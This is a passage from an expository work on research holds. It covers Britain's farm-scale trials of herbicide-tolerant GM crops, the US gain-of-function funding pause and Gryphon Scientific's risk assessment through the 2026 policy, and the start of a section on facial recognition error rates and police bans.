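When Britain held back genetically modified (GM) crops at the end of the 1990s, it organised the safety research much faster than NIH had. The government and the biotechnology industry arranged the hold on commercial growing together with a large field experiment, and the results largely determined the government's position on each crop.

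The crops were beet, maize and oilseed rape, a plant grown for its oil. Companies had altered them to survive a broad-spectrum herbicide, which kills almost every other plant, so a farmer could spray the whole field after the crop came up. Conservationists feared that this would kill too many weeds. Many insects live on the weeds, birds eat the seeds, and farmland birds were already in decline. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, raised the concern with ministers in 1998.

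### The agreement between government and industry

SCIMAC, an industry group representing farmers, plant breeders, the seed trade and biotechnology companies, first offered to introduce the crops gradually. In Farmers Weekly's *Path is clearing for GM crop expansion in UK*, an advocate of the scheme promised "no flood of the stuff". But companies could sell seed from the programme if the crop had all its approvals, according to Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament. In November 1998 the two sides had not yet agreed how the farm-scale plantings would work.

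A House of Lords committee opposed banning all GM crops for a fixed number of years because it could not see how anyone would decide that there was reason to lift the ban. It preferred trials of specific crops, as one of its members explained in a debate recorded in Hansard (1999).

On 5 November 1999, the environment minister, Michael Meacher, announced an agreement close to what the committee wanted. Nobody would grow GM crops commercially until the trials were over. Until 2002, companies could plant only 20 to 25 fields of each crop a year for the trials, and BioCentury's *GMO cropping on ice* (1999) reported that growers could not profit from the produce. According to UK Parliament's *GM Farm Trials* (September 2000), the condition for ending the hold was that the government was satisfied with the assessment of possible environmental harm.

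These limits kept companies from using the research exemption for trial plots to launch a crop commercially. Under the 1998 scheme, a company could have sold seed from an approved crop while scientists were still counting weeds in the trials, but under the new terms it gained only evidence from the plots.

The agreement applied even to crops with European marketing consent (Hansard, 2001). Of the crops in the trials, only the maize had that consent. The beet and rape had permits for experimental release, which required growers to destroy the plants afterwards. The maize still faced a legal barrier because no variety of it was on the national seed list in February 2004 (Hansard, 2004). The voluntary hold therefore kept less off the market than its wording implies, though companies would have had more reason to press for a listing without it.

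SCIMAC supplied the fields and the crops, and the government paid independent researchers to study the wildlife. The budget for the ecological work was £4.4 million from March 1999 to December 2003, or about £16,500 for each field eventually used (Hansard, 2000). Normally, a company that wants to sell a GM crop has to supply the environmental evidence itself. For these crops, the government and the industry had agreed that more research was needed before anyone could consider general cultivation. Hartley (1999), writing in the Eastern Daily Press, expected the three-year wait to cost the industry millions of pounds.

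### Two crops in one field

The experiment, which officials called the Farm Scale Evaluations, tested the hypothesis that managing a herbicide-tolerant crop has the same effect on the number and variety of weeds and invertebrates as managing the conventional version of that crop. *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* describes it as a study of crop management more than of genetic modification. The researchers wanted to know what happened to a field when farmers could spray it in a new way, not whether an altered gene was dangerous.

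The researchers split each field in two and chose at random which half would get the GM crop. The farmer sowed a conventional variety in the other half and treated it as usual. Because both halves had the same soil, weather and history, any consistent difference between them probably came from the crop and its herbicide. The researchers picked the fields from a list that SCIMAC had drawn up, aiming to represent the range of British farms.

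A pilot in 1999 used a handful of fields. The main trials ran from 2000 to 2002. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning* gives the final numbers as 68 fields of maize, 67 of spring oilseed rape, 66 of beet and 65 of winter oilseed rape, which farmers sow in autumn.

The researchers worked at fixed points along lines running 32 metres into the crop. They germinated weed seeds from soil samples, counted seedlings before and after spraying, and weighed the weeds when the crop was mature. They collected insects with a suction device, holding it down for ten seconds each time. They also counted slugs, spiders, beetles, bees and butterflies. They could not count every species, so they chose ones likely to reveal wider changes. GeneWatch, a campaign group, complained that the selection left out earthworms and soil microbes.

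An experiment's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003), in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations*, calculated that about 60 fields per crop would be enough for useful conclusions. With 15 fields, the margin of error would have been about twice as wide. For the spring crops, the trials had more than three times as many replicates as any of 82 comparable ecological experiments.

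Friends of the Earth still questioned the trials' statistical power in March 2003, before anyone outside the project had seen the results. Les Firbank, one of the scientists, replied that the power target had never applied to each species separately, and that the team would look for patterns across species. GMWatch (2003) also quotes the president of the Royal Statistical Society, who thought many of the criticisms were valid but not unique to these trials. The criticisms mattered most for rare species, where a finding of no difference might mean only that there were too few animals to count.

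An independent steering committee, with members from universities, government and conservation groups, oversaw the methods and reported to the minister. This kept oversight more separate from the experiments than in the polyoma tests, where one of the experimenters also advised on the rules. Industry still had some influence through its list of farms, and growers who wanted approval could in theory have sprayed the GM half lightly. If any did, it didn't help much, because most of the results went against the GM crops.

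### What the trials found

The team published its results for the three spring-sown crops on 16 October 2003. Heard, Hawes and colleagues (2003) found in *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* that weeds in the GM beet and rape weighed a third to a sixth as much as those in the conventional halves of the fields and dropped correspondingly fewer seeds. The soil afterwards held about 20% fewer weed seeds. The variety of weeds changed little.

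In beet, the difference in weed numbers between the GM and conventional halves of a field depended on the time of year. Farmers sprayed the conventional half early, and for a while it had only about a fifth as many weeds as the GM half. After they sprayed the GM half with the broad-spectrum herbicide, it had fewer weeds than the conventional half. Researchers who stopped surveying wildlife in late spring could therefore have recommended GM beet.

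Maize gave the opposite result. Late in the season, weeds in the GM half weighed 82% more than those in the conventional half, and they dropped 87% more seeds.

These measurements covered only one season of GM crops. Farmers then planted the whole field with ordinary crops of their choice, and the team returned to see whether the difference lasted. *Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks* (Firbank, Rothery and colleagues, 2006) reports the ratio of the number of weed seeds in the soil of the GM half to the number in the conventional half, where 1 means no difference.

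| Crop | Before sowing | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Spring oilseed rape | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Maize | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.33 |

Spring rape is the clearest case, because the two halves of each field started almost equal and the gap that later opened between them persisted. In beet, the gap had mostly closed by the second year, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The GM maize halves happened to start with 11% more seeds, which may explain part of their later lead. Firbank and colleagues expected the differences for maize and rape to grow with each rotation, since weeds produce far more seed in these crops than in the cereals that farmers grow between them.

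The results for winter oilseed rape followed in 2005, a year after the government made its decision on the other crops. The GM crop again left fewer seeds of broad-leaved weeds in the soil, and the effect lasted at least two years.

### The argument over atrazine

In about three-quarters of the maize fields, farmers had sprayed the conventional half with atrazine, a persistent weedkiller applied before weeds emerge. The European Union was withdrawing atrazine, mainly because it contaminates groundwater. GM maize had therefore done better than a method that farmers would soon have to give up, and it may have done so only because that method was so harsh.

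According to a party statement, the Green Liberal Democrats' *GM Trials Flawed from Outset* (2003), the former minister Meacher told Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee in October 2003 that the organisation running the trials had known of the coming ban on atrazine. If so, that was a failure of planning. But the trials were supposed to compare GM crops with what farmers actually did, and most maize growers used atrazine.

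Joe Perry, who had led the statistical design, and his colleagues reanalysed the data, comparing the GM maize with the conventional fields where farmers had used weedkillers other than atrazine. The Independent reported that the GM fields still had about 1.5 times as much wildlife, an advantage about a third smaller than the original figure. The evidence was thin because the EU was also withdrawing atrazine's close chemical relatives, and only four of the fields in the analysis had used none of them. The team had to forecast what farmers would spray instead. Its conclusion that the advantage would shrink but not disappear is plausible, but how much would remain is much less certain.

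The reanalysis appeared in *Nature* on 5 March 2004, the same day as the committee's report. The committee called the maize comparison invalid and wanted no commercial planting until scientists had tested the crop again, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). The government announced its decision four days later. Elliot Morley, Meacher's successor, said he had read the report over the weekend and found nothing new in it. He also pointed out that the committee had never invited the trial scientists to answer its criticisms. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2004), his opponents replied that leaked minutes showed a cabinet committee had settled the matter weeks earlier.

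The committee was too harsh in calling the comparison invalid, but it was right to ask for another test. At the original cost per field, 60 more fields of maize would have cost about £1 million. The government didn't expect anyone to plant the crop commercially before spring 2005, so researchers could have done at least part of the work in the summer of 2004 without delaying anyone.

### From the evidence to the decision

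The government had an outside body interpret the results before ministers acted. The Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), its statutory adviser on GM organisms, received 68 written submissions and held public meetings in London and Edinburgh. In January 2004 ACRE advised that growing GM beet and spring rape as in the trials would harm weed populations and probably the birds that depend on them (SeedQuest, *Farm-scale evaluation results*, 2004). The harm to birds was an inference, since half a field is too small to show effects on a bird population. ACRE found no such harm from maize. It stressed that other ways of managing the crops might have different effects.

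On 9 March the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, followed this advice closely. Hansard (2004) records that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the beet and rape anywhere in the EU under the management used in the trials. It would accept the maize if farmers grew it as in the trials or in another way that did no environmental harm, and if the companies monitored changes in herbicide use on conventional maize and submitted new evidence to renew their consent after October 2006.

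The last of the five questions to ask of any hold is whether the results decided how it ended. Here they decided the government's position. Following the results of a single experiment, it accepted the maize and opposed the beet and rape, and it's hard to see what other consideration would have divided the crops that way. It would not have opposed the beet and rape merely to please the industry, or accepted the maize merely to please the public.

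As a result, none of the crops was grown commercially. On 31 March the German company Bayer CropScience withdrew its maize, Chardon LL, the only variety that could have gone ahead. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) quotes the company's complaint that the conditions still lacked details and would cause "yet another open-ended period of delay". By then the variety was five years old, and Bayer said further uncertainty would make it unviable.

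The dates support Bayer's complaint. If planting had begun in spring 2005, the company could have counted on two seasons before its consent expired. It also faced new rules for keeping GM and ordinary crops apart, and Beckett wanted the GM industry to fund any compensation for farmers whose crops were contaminated. Many shops and shoppers didn't want GM food. Morley answered that the government had always left the question of whether GM crops were worth growing to the market. But seed varieties go out of date, so a long hold can make a product unviable even if it passes its tests.

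### What the trials left open

The trials did not test whether GM food was safe to eat. A separate government review of the science found no verifiable ill effects after people and animals had eaten GM products for seven years. ACRE also noted that the trials did not cover *gene flow* (the movement of genes into other crops or wild plants through pollen), which other teams studied.

Gene flow was the best reason to object to the trials themselves. Greenpeace's chief scientist, Doug Parr, told edie, an environmental news site, that with GM organisms "it's impossible to assess the risk without encountering the risk". The seriousness of the risk depends on the crop. Maize has no wild relatives in Britain and its seeds rarely survive the winter, so researchers could end a maize trial by destroying the plants. Beet has wild relatives but seldom flowers before harvest, and the rules required growers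 to remove any plants that did. Oilseed rape flowers and has wild relatives nearby, so it is the hardest of the three to defend as a reversible experiment.

Some GM oilseed rape was also growing outside the trials by accident. In 1999 and 2000, about 400 British farmers sowed some 5,000 hectares with Canadian seed that was roughly 1% GM. Stray pollen had probably contaminated the seed crop, although it stood at least four kilometres from any GM crop. The trial rules could not prevent this because the seed was supposed to be conventional. The trials themselves could cover no more than about 1,000 hectares a year, with up to 25 fields of each crop and 10 hectares of GM plants per field.

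The hold was also based on the wrong feature, whether a crop was genetically modified. ACRE expected herbicide-tolerant crops from ordinary breeding to have similar effects on weeds, yet no agreement held those crops back. Beckett told the Commons that the best and the worst crops for wildlife in the trials were both conventional, and that the government had far less control over how farmers managed conventional crops.

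Public consent was a separate problem. Partway through the trials, the government said its decision would rest on more than their results, according to Just Food's *Public debate on GM crops before commercialisation, says Beckett*. The national debate that followed found general unease and little support for early commercial growing. Ministers said, truthfully, that they had never meant it as a referendum. But weed counts from maize fields gave people who objected to GM food on other grounds no reason to change their minds. The industry now faced a condition for release with no clear point at which it would be met.

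In 1999 Greenpeace organised a campaign to destroy GM crops on the farms taking part, and Highland Council used its planning powers to try to delay a trial in Scotland. The steering committee planned spare sites, partly because people were "going around trashing sites", as a spokesperson said in edie's *GM committee publishes rules for next year’s UK trials*. The precaution worked, since every crop ended up with more than 60 fields. A few nights' damage could have ruined a season of an experiment a quarter of the size.

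### Whether the research would have happened anyway

Some of the research would probably have happened without the hold. In 1998 Farmers Weekly was already describing plans for farm-scale ecological trials, when the industry still expected to introduce its crops gradually alongside them. English Nature gave its warning before the 1999 agreement, and the Soil Association, which opposes GM crops, credited Meacher's insistence, according to FarmingUK's *Soil Association responds to ACRE report*. A determined minister could have funded ecologists without a hold. A 2001 EU directive also required companies to assess how a GM crop would change farmers' practices, so they would have had to study the question to some extent.

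Other countries' experience suggests that Britain would have studied the crops' effects on wildlife much less well without the hold. American farmers had grown herbicide-tolerant crops since 1996, and by 1998 GM crops covered 34 million hectares worldwide. Companies and governments there could have split fields and counted weeds. Yet Morley knew of few other countries that had turned down GM crops after a thorough field trial of their effects on wildlife, and Perry and colleagues found no comparable experiment of similar size anywhere.

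The hold probably helped most by securing the industry's cooperation. The industry body SCIMAC controlled the seed and found the farms, and with commercial growing suspended, its members could reach the market only through the trials. The hold also avoided Collingridge's dilemma, because the trials produced results before farmers had reorganised their work around the new crops.

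## Risk assessment during the gain-of-function funding pause

When the United States stopped funding some gain-of-function research in October 2014, it paid a consulting firm to estimate the risks of the experiments from published research, interviews and computer models. Britain, by contrast, had paid ecologists to count weeds and insects in more than 260 fields during its hold on GM crops. The firm's report helped to identify the most dangerous experiments, but nobody knew how often laboratories had accidents, and the government still lacks good figures.

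*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, generally defines gain-of-function research as altering an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. The dispute concerns a small part of this research, in which the organism might cause a pandemic and the new trait might make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists who do these experiments hope to learn which natural changes in a virus to watch for, and to have vaccines and drugs ready in time. Critics fear that a modified virus will escape from a laboratory, or that someone will steal it or misuse the published results.

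### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

The controversy began in late 2011 over whether to publish two NIH-funded experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Influenza researchers responded with a voluntary moratorium of about a year on this kind of H5N1 work. In 2012 the US government issued a general policy on research that others could misuse and a framework for H5N1 studies. Both were procedures for reviewing proposals rather than studies of the risk.

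Accidents with other microbes led to the second pause. As Akst reported in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, up to 75 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were exposed to anthrax in June 2014, and a few weeks later staff at the Food and Drug Administration found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. Neither incident involved gain-of-function work, but federal laboratories that could lose track of smallpox could presumably also make mistakes with a modified influenza virus.

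On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a one-year review and a funding pause. According to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Researchers could still test natural strains unless the tests were likely to have such an effect. The government asked scientists who already had funding, including private funding, to stop covered projects voluntarily.

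NIH initially halted 18 projects. It sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). It later exempted several projects to develop an animal model of MERS, which scientists need in order to study the disease and test treatments.

Three bodies shared the review. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, would help design a risk assessment and then recommend a policy. NIH would hire a private contractor to do the assessment, and the National Academies would hold two public conferences. The first conference, in December 2014, drew 140 people in person and about 300 online. Its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, wanted a list of the questions and differences of opinion that would matter most to the final decision, and did not ask participants to agree.

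### How Gryphon Scientific estimated the risks

NIH gave the contract to Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. The firm's principal investigator presented the results to the advisory board on 7 January 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study with three parts, covering accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. The study assessed how much more dangerous a modified strain was than the natural one, and what scientists could learn only from modified strains.

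To estimate the risk from accidents, the team multiplied three quantities:

1. the probability that someone outside containment becomes infected
2. the probability that the resulting outbreak escapes local control
3. the consequences of a global outbreak.

The team estimated the first with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it. For the second, it simulated the first few infections in a community, where each patient infects a random number of others while health officials try to stop the spread. For the third, it used a standard epidemic model that moves people between susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups. Many of the inputs were uncertain, so the team gave each a range of values and ran the calculation many times.

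The first calculation produced these figures for natural strains. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with stricter precautions at each level.

| Virus | Biosafety level | Chance of a laboratory-acquired infection, relative to seasonal influenza | Range from the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | 2 | 1 | |
| Bird flu | 3 | 0.43 | 0.21–0.90 |
| Pandemic influenza | 3 | 0.10 | 0.07–0.15 |
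| SARS | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| MERS | 3 | 0.01 | 0.006–0.02 |

The bird flu figure consists mostly of infections in wild birds. Seasonal influenza has the highest figure and is the only virus in the table that laboratories handle at biosafety level 2. Casagrande suggested that moving modified seasonal strains to level 3 might offset the added risk of modification, mainly because workers there have extra respiratory protection. A laboratory could make this change without waiting for a national policy.

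Even with the most contagious influenza viruses, only a small minority of laboratory accidents would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

The study's main conclusion was that an influenza strain would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it made ill. It found that every other combination of traits would pose less total risk than the natural influenza strain of 1918. But the 1918 strain killed tens of millions of people, so a considerably less dangerous virus could still be too dangerous to risk releasing.

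The second part of the study, on deliberate misuse, used the same epidemic models, because once an outbreak is spreading, how it started makes little difference. The risk does depend heavily on who is infected first. Laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate them, but if a thief secretly infected a member of the public, nobody would be watching for symptoms. Gryphon calculated that one such event every 50 to 200 years would create as much risk as all the accidents. It concluded from past incidents that security deserved as much attention as accident prevention. It also judged that publishing new influenza studies would add little to the danger, because scientists had already published most of the sensitive information.

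For the third part, the team collected every published argument for and against the research and contacted everyone who had made one. It also interviewed the researchers and experts on vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance. For coronaviruses, it found that some gain-of-function methods were essential for developing realistic animal models and getting new treatments approved, while others had workable alternatives. The MERS projects that NIH had exempted used the essential methods, so the exemptions look sensible in hindsight.

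### What the models could not supply

An example with invented numbers shows why Gryphon compared strains instead of estimating the risk of each one. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an infection outside containment, one infection in 20 leads to a pandemic, and a pandemic kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 500 deaths a year. If the accident rate could be ten times higher or lower, the expected toll could be anywhere from 50 to 5,000. But a modification that doubles the chance of an infection leading to a pandemic doubles the expected toll, whatever the accident rate is.

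The comparison is therefore much more reliable than the total. But a funder deciding whether an experiment is worth doing needs the total, because doubling a risk may be acceptable if the risk is negligible but not if it is large.

To know the total risk, the funder would need to know how often laboratories have accidents. Casagrande's team found gaps in the published literature on how laboratories worked, including how often they experimented on ferrets, how many animals they infected and how much virus they used. The team filled these gaps by interviewing researchers, because only people who do the work know such details. These researchers had an interest in the study's conclusions, since a high estimate might end their funding. Independent records would have been better evidence, even if none of the researchers misled the team.

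Another large uncertainty was what animal experiments reveal about people. Scientists study influenza in ferrets because ferrets' respiratory system resembles ours. But Casagrande said greater transmission between caged ferrets couldn't be converted into a rate of spread in a human city. He couldn't say whether existing lab-made strains were already dangerous to people or would have to change further. How fast a disease spreads also depends on how people behave during the outbreak. For seasonal influenza, the study left open whether an epidemic from a laboratory would add to the usual yearly deaths or partly replace them.

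More research could not have removed all of this uncertainty, because no one can ethically release a modified virus among people to test whether the results in ferrets hold for humans. Accident rates are much easier to study. The government could have required every laboratory to report accidents to one office. It could also have paid researchers to watch people carry out routine procedures with a harmless microbe and count the spills. Neither would have required a dangerous virus, so the funding pause did not obstruct this work, whereas the rules on recombinant DNA had obstructed the polyoma tests.

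Later official reviews show no sign that the government then paid anyone to collect these data. In March 2025, nine years after Casagrande's presentation, the Congressional Research Service found that public data on laboratory incidents were still difficult to obtain. Some incidents are reported to NIH or another agency, depending on the microbe and the funding source, while others are never reported outside the institution where they happened. No single repository collects them all. GAO has recommended making one federal body responsible for evaluating high-containment laboratories and assessing their combined risk, but the government hadn't done so as of December 2025.

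The pause mainly produced a synthesis of existing knowledge rather than new research. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) drew on facts as varied as duck populations and the frequency of earthquakes. Gryphon's interviews produced some new information about laboratory practice, and the report's supplements include a durability assessment of culture flasks, which may have involved new tests. The synthesis was valuable because no one else had brought so much of the evidence together, but the most useful missing number was still unmeasured.

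There was still little evidence a decade later. When GAO searched scientific journals for work from 2019 to 2024 on the risks and benefits of this research, it found only 11 relevant sources, including seven commentaries and two research articles. GAO also reviewed a 2016 report by the advisory board because it summarised the commissioned study.

### The case for pausing first

The best argument for the pause is that people outside the field should independently estimate the risk before the government funds more of the research. Before the pause, the scientists who wanted to do the experiments and the agency that funded them had made most of the decisions. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, defended the research but said its risks "need to be understood better". If a single mistake could start a pandemic, it makes sense to wait several months for an assessment. The pause also disrupted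 less research than a ban on all work with these viruses would have, because it affected only a few projects and left research on natural strains alone.

NIH both funded the experiments and hired the firm that assessed them, so the assessment was not fully independent. But its conclusions didn't consistently favour either side. Critics could cite the finding that one kind of modified influenza would be more dangerous than any known natural strain, and virologists could cite the finding that some coronavirus work had no substitute.

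Scientists who defended the halted work replied that viruses keep changing whether or not anyone studies them, so delaying research also carries a risk. If researchers know which changes to expect, they can prepare vaccines and drugs before a new strain appears. The original pause had also stopped work on MERS while the disease was killing people. NIH largely resolved that complaint by granting exemptions, which also showed that the pause had at first covered too many projects.

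Some researchers doubted that any assessment could settle the matter, because it would require predicting future events from little data and because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Others answered that engineers and regulators routinely assess risks with incomplete data. Gryphon's comparisons were useful for deciding which experiments needed the most scrutiny, but they couldn't establish how much risk the government should accept.

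Experts still dispute the benefits too. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of the seven called the advances only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One expert said it had helped scientists quickly test whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. An expert on the other side said that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that no one knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear there.

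### The review process that ended the pause

The advisory board issued its final advice in May 2016. It proposed closer federal oversight for a small category of work it called "gain-of-function research of concern", which could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The 2014 pause had applied to increases in either trait. The narrower category closely matches the combination of traits Gryphon had singled out, which is probably the assessment's clearest effect on policy.

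The White House published guidance based on a similar idea in January 2017. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, turned it into a review framework that allowed NIH to fund the research again. The review had been planned for one year, but the pause lasted 38 months, including 19 after the board had finished its work. Gryphon's study took only eight months, so most of the delay had nothing to do with waiting for evidence.

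Different results from the risk assessment might not have changed how the pause ended. The government had promised to lift it once there was a new policy, whatever the assessment found. A more alarming estimate might have led to stricter rules, but nobody had said in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable.

Under the 2017 framework, a group at HHS reviewed proposals for work that scientists expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. NIH could not fund the work before this review. The group considered the risks and benefits and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. No other federal agency set up such a process.

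By 2020 the group had completed only two reviews, both in private and both apparently of influenza work that predated the framework. One explanation is that very little research met the narrow definition. Another, which critics preferred, is that NIH didn't refer projects it should have. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which was right, because they didn't see the proposals NIH had decided not to refer.

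In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS standardise the terms it used to identify such projects, and tell the public who was on the review group and how it applied its criteria. HHS had done neither by December 2025. GAO's 2026 report found a similar problem with HHS's other risk reviews. HHS agencies generally had sound procedures for assessing pathogen research, but the department told other federal officials, and not the public, how many projects were higher-risk and what safeguards they had. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to publish more. By then, however, federal departments had carried out all but nine of GAO's 58 recommendations on laboratory safety and security from the past decade.

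The framework also applied only to federally funded research. In a 2023 study, Gryphon estimated that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. A company that modified a virus with its own money could skip the review.

### The dispute over work in Wuhan

The best-known argument about the limits of the pause concerns a study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH had funded it through the EcoHealth Alliance, a US research organisation, under a 2014 project on the risk of new bat coronaviruses. The researchers modified a bat virus and found that the modified version could infect human cells.

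Some people say the pause should have stopped this study, and that HHS should later have reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Others answer that the modification didn't make the virus more transmissible, because the original could already infect human cells. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH concluded that neither the pause nor the framework applied.

NIH's reading was defensible, since the pause covered only experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make a virus more dangerous. But the rule itself is weak, because scientists do some of these experiments to find out what will happen, and a study not meant to make a virus more dangerous can still do so. The people best placed to predict the result are usually the applicants, who want the funding. An independent panel would have faced the same scientific uncertainty, but would have had no financial reason to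 favour the experiment.

Whether the pause covered this study is a separate question from how COVID-19 began. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the pandemic virus probably came from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic members said natural and laboratory origins both remained plausible. None of the sources GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitely resulted from gain-of-function research, and neither did seven of its eight experts. The eighth considered it proven beyond a reasonable doubt that COVID-19 came from such research.

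The American Society for Microbiology knew of no laboratory-acquired infections from this research, but that is only moderately reassuring. Many incidents are never made public, and without the accident data that Gryphon needed in 2016, nobody can say how many infections to expect if the research were dangerous.

### From a pause to a funding ban

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, that combined the rules on misuse with those on enhanced pathogens. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported in July that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied to the research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

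NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update* of May 2025. The following month it ended some projects in foreign countries and suspended others. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. NIH had flagged another 172 for possible suspension.

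The emphasis on tuberculosis is surprising if the purpose was to prevent pandemics, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Gryphon had studied only influenza, SARS and MERS, so its assessment does not support stopping tuberculosis research. The order used a much broader definition than the advisory board's, and officials applied it before anyone had published a comparable assessment of the other microbes.

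NIH's new director, Jay Bhattacharya, made a simpler case for the order. At the signing, he said that "the conduct of this research does not protect us from pandemics" and that a virus might escape by accident. GAO's experts disagreed about the research's benefits, but if he is right that they are close to zero, the government doesn't need an accurate accident rate to justify stopping.

The 120 days ended in early September 2025 with no new policy (Reason, 2025), and the suspension continued. Some members of Congress wanted a separate body to make the decision, and that month a Senate committee sent the full Senate the *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

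The replacement appeared on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turns part of the suspension into a ban with no end date. Federal agencies may not fund research that could significantly harm society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes. These include making a microbe more harmful, making it spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. The policy also covers threats to animals and crops, and it isn't limited to a list of microbes.

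Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can still receive funding if a new independent body finds that it falls outside the ban. This corrects one of the main weaknesses of the 2017 system. The reviewers must have no conflicts of interest, should normally answer within 90 days and must publish a report each year. Each year they may also check up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that the rules didn't apply. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

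The policy doesn't cover private laboratories that receive no federal money, although the government says it will explore laws that would. Universities with federal grants must report relevant work funded by other sources, which should reveal some research that previously went unreported. But the policy creates no national record of laboratory accidents, and it cites no new assessment of the risks.

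Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the rules could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, believes they are meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports both comments and adds that about 40 projects remained suspended and that some of the halted work concerned antibodies.

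Lipsitch's worry seems well founded. The policy counts an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but gives no number, so one panel could dismiss a 1% chance that another would treat as decisive. With penalties this severe, many scientists will probably avoid any experiment near the boundary, including some that would make research safer. For example, testing whether a weakened laboratory strain could regain its strength may require trying to make it do so.

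The suspension of flagged projects is still a hold, and the condition for lifting it is administrative. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it will end once the agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The policy allowed 90 days for the review body, until 18 October 2026. It gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one place and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, listed no such guidance from NIH and described the flagged research as still paused.

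## Facial recognition: accuracy tests, bans and reversals

In Britain's field trials and the gain-of-function review, much of the research began because of a hold. Researchers had already published influential accuracy tests of facial recognition before the holds on it began, and campaigners used those tests to argue for bans. From 2019, several American cities, states and companies stopped some or all police use of the software. Hardly any of them named research that would allow that use to resume, and most of the later evidence came from police forces that had kept using the software.

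### How a computer matches faces

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, then scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the software treats the two photographs as showing the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe its two main uses in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. *One-to-one matching* compares a face with a single stored photograph, such as when a phone unlocks for its owner. *One-to-many matching* compares a face with a whole database, such as when a detective looks for a shoplifter among old mugshots.

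A facial recognition system makes a *false match*, or false positive, when it links photographs of two different people, and a false negative when it fails to link two photographs of the same person. A second attempt usually fixes a false negative on a phone, but a false match in a police search can put the wrong person under suspicion. Raising the similarity threshold for a match reduces false matches but misses more genuine ones, so a police force that wants more leads has a reason to set the threshold low.

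Even a very low error rate can produce false matches in a large database. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, and a detective searches 1.6 million mugshots for someone who isn't among them. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,600,000, or about 80%. At ten times that error rate, a false match is practically certain. Some developers have found ways to avoid this, and Grother and colleagues tested several algorithms whose false positive rates hardly depended on database size.

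Some police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps the 50 most similar, and an officer decides whether any of them is the suspect. If the suspect isn't in the database, all 50 are wrong. The result then depends on the officer, and the research that Grother and colleagues cite suggests that people's skill at this task varies widely and is often poor.

### The tests that came first

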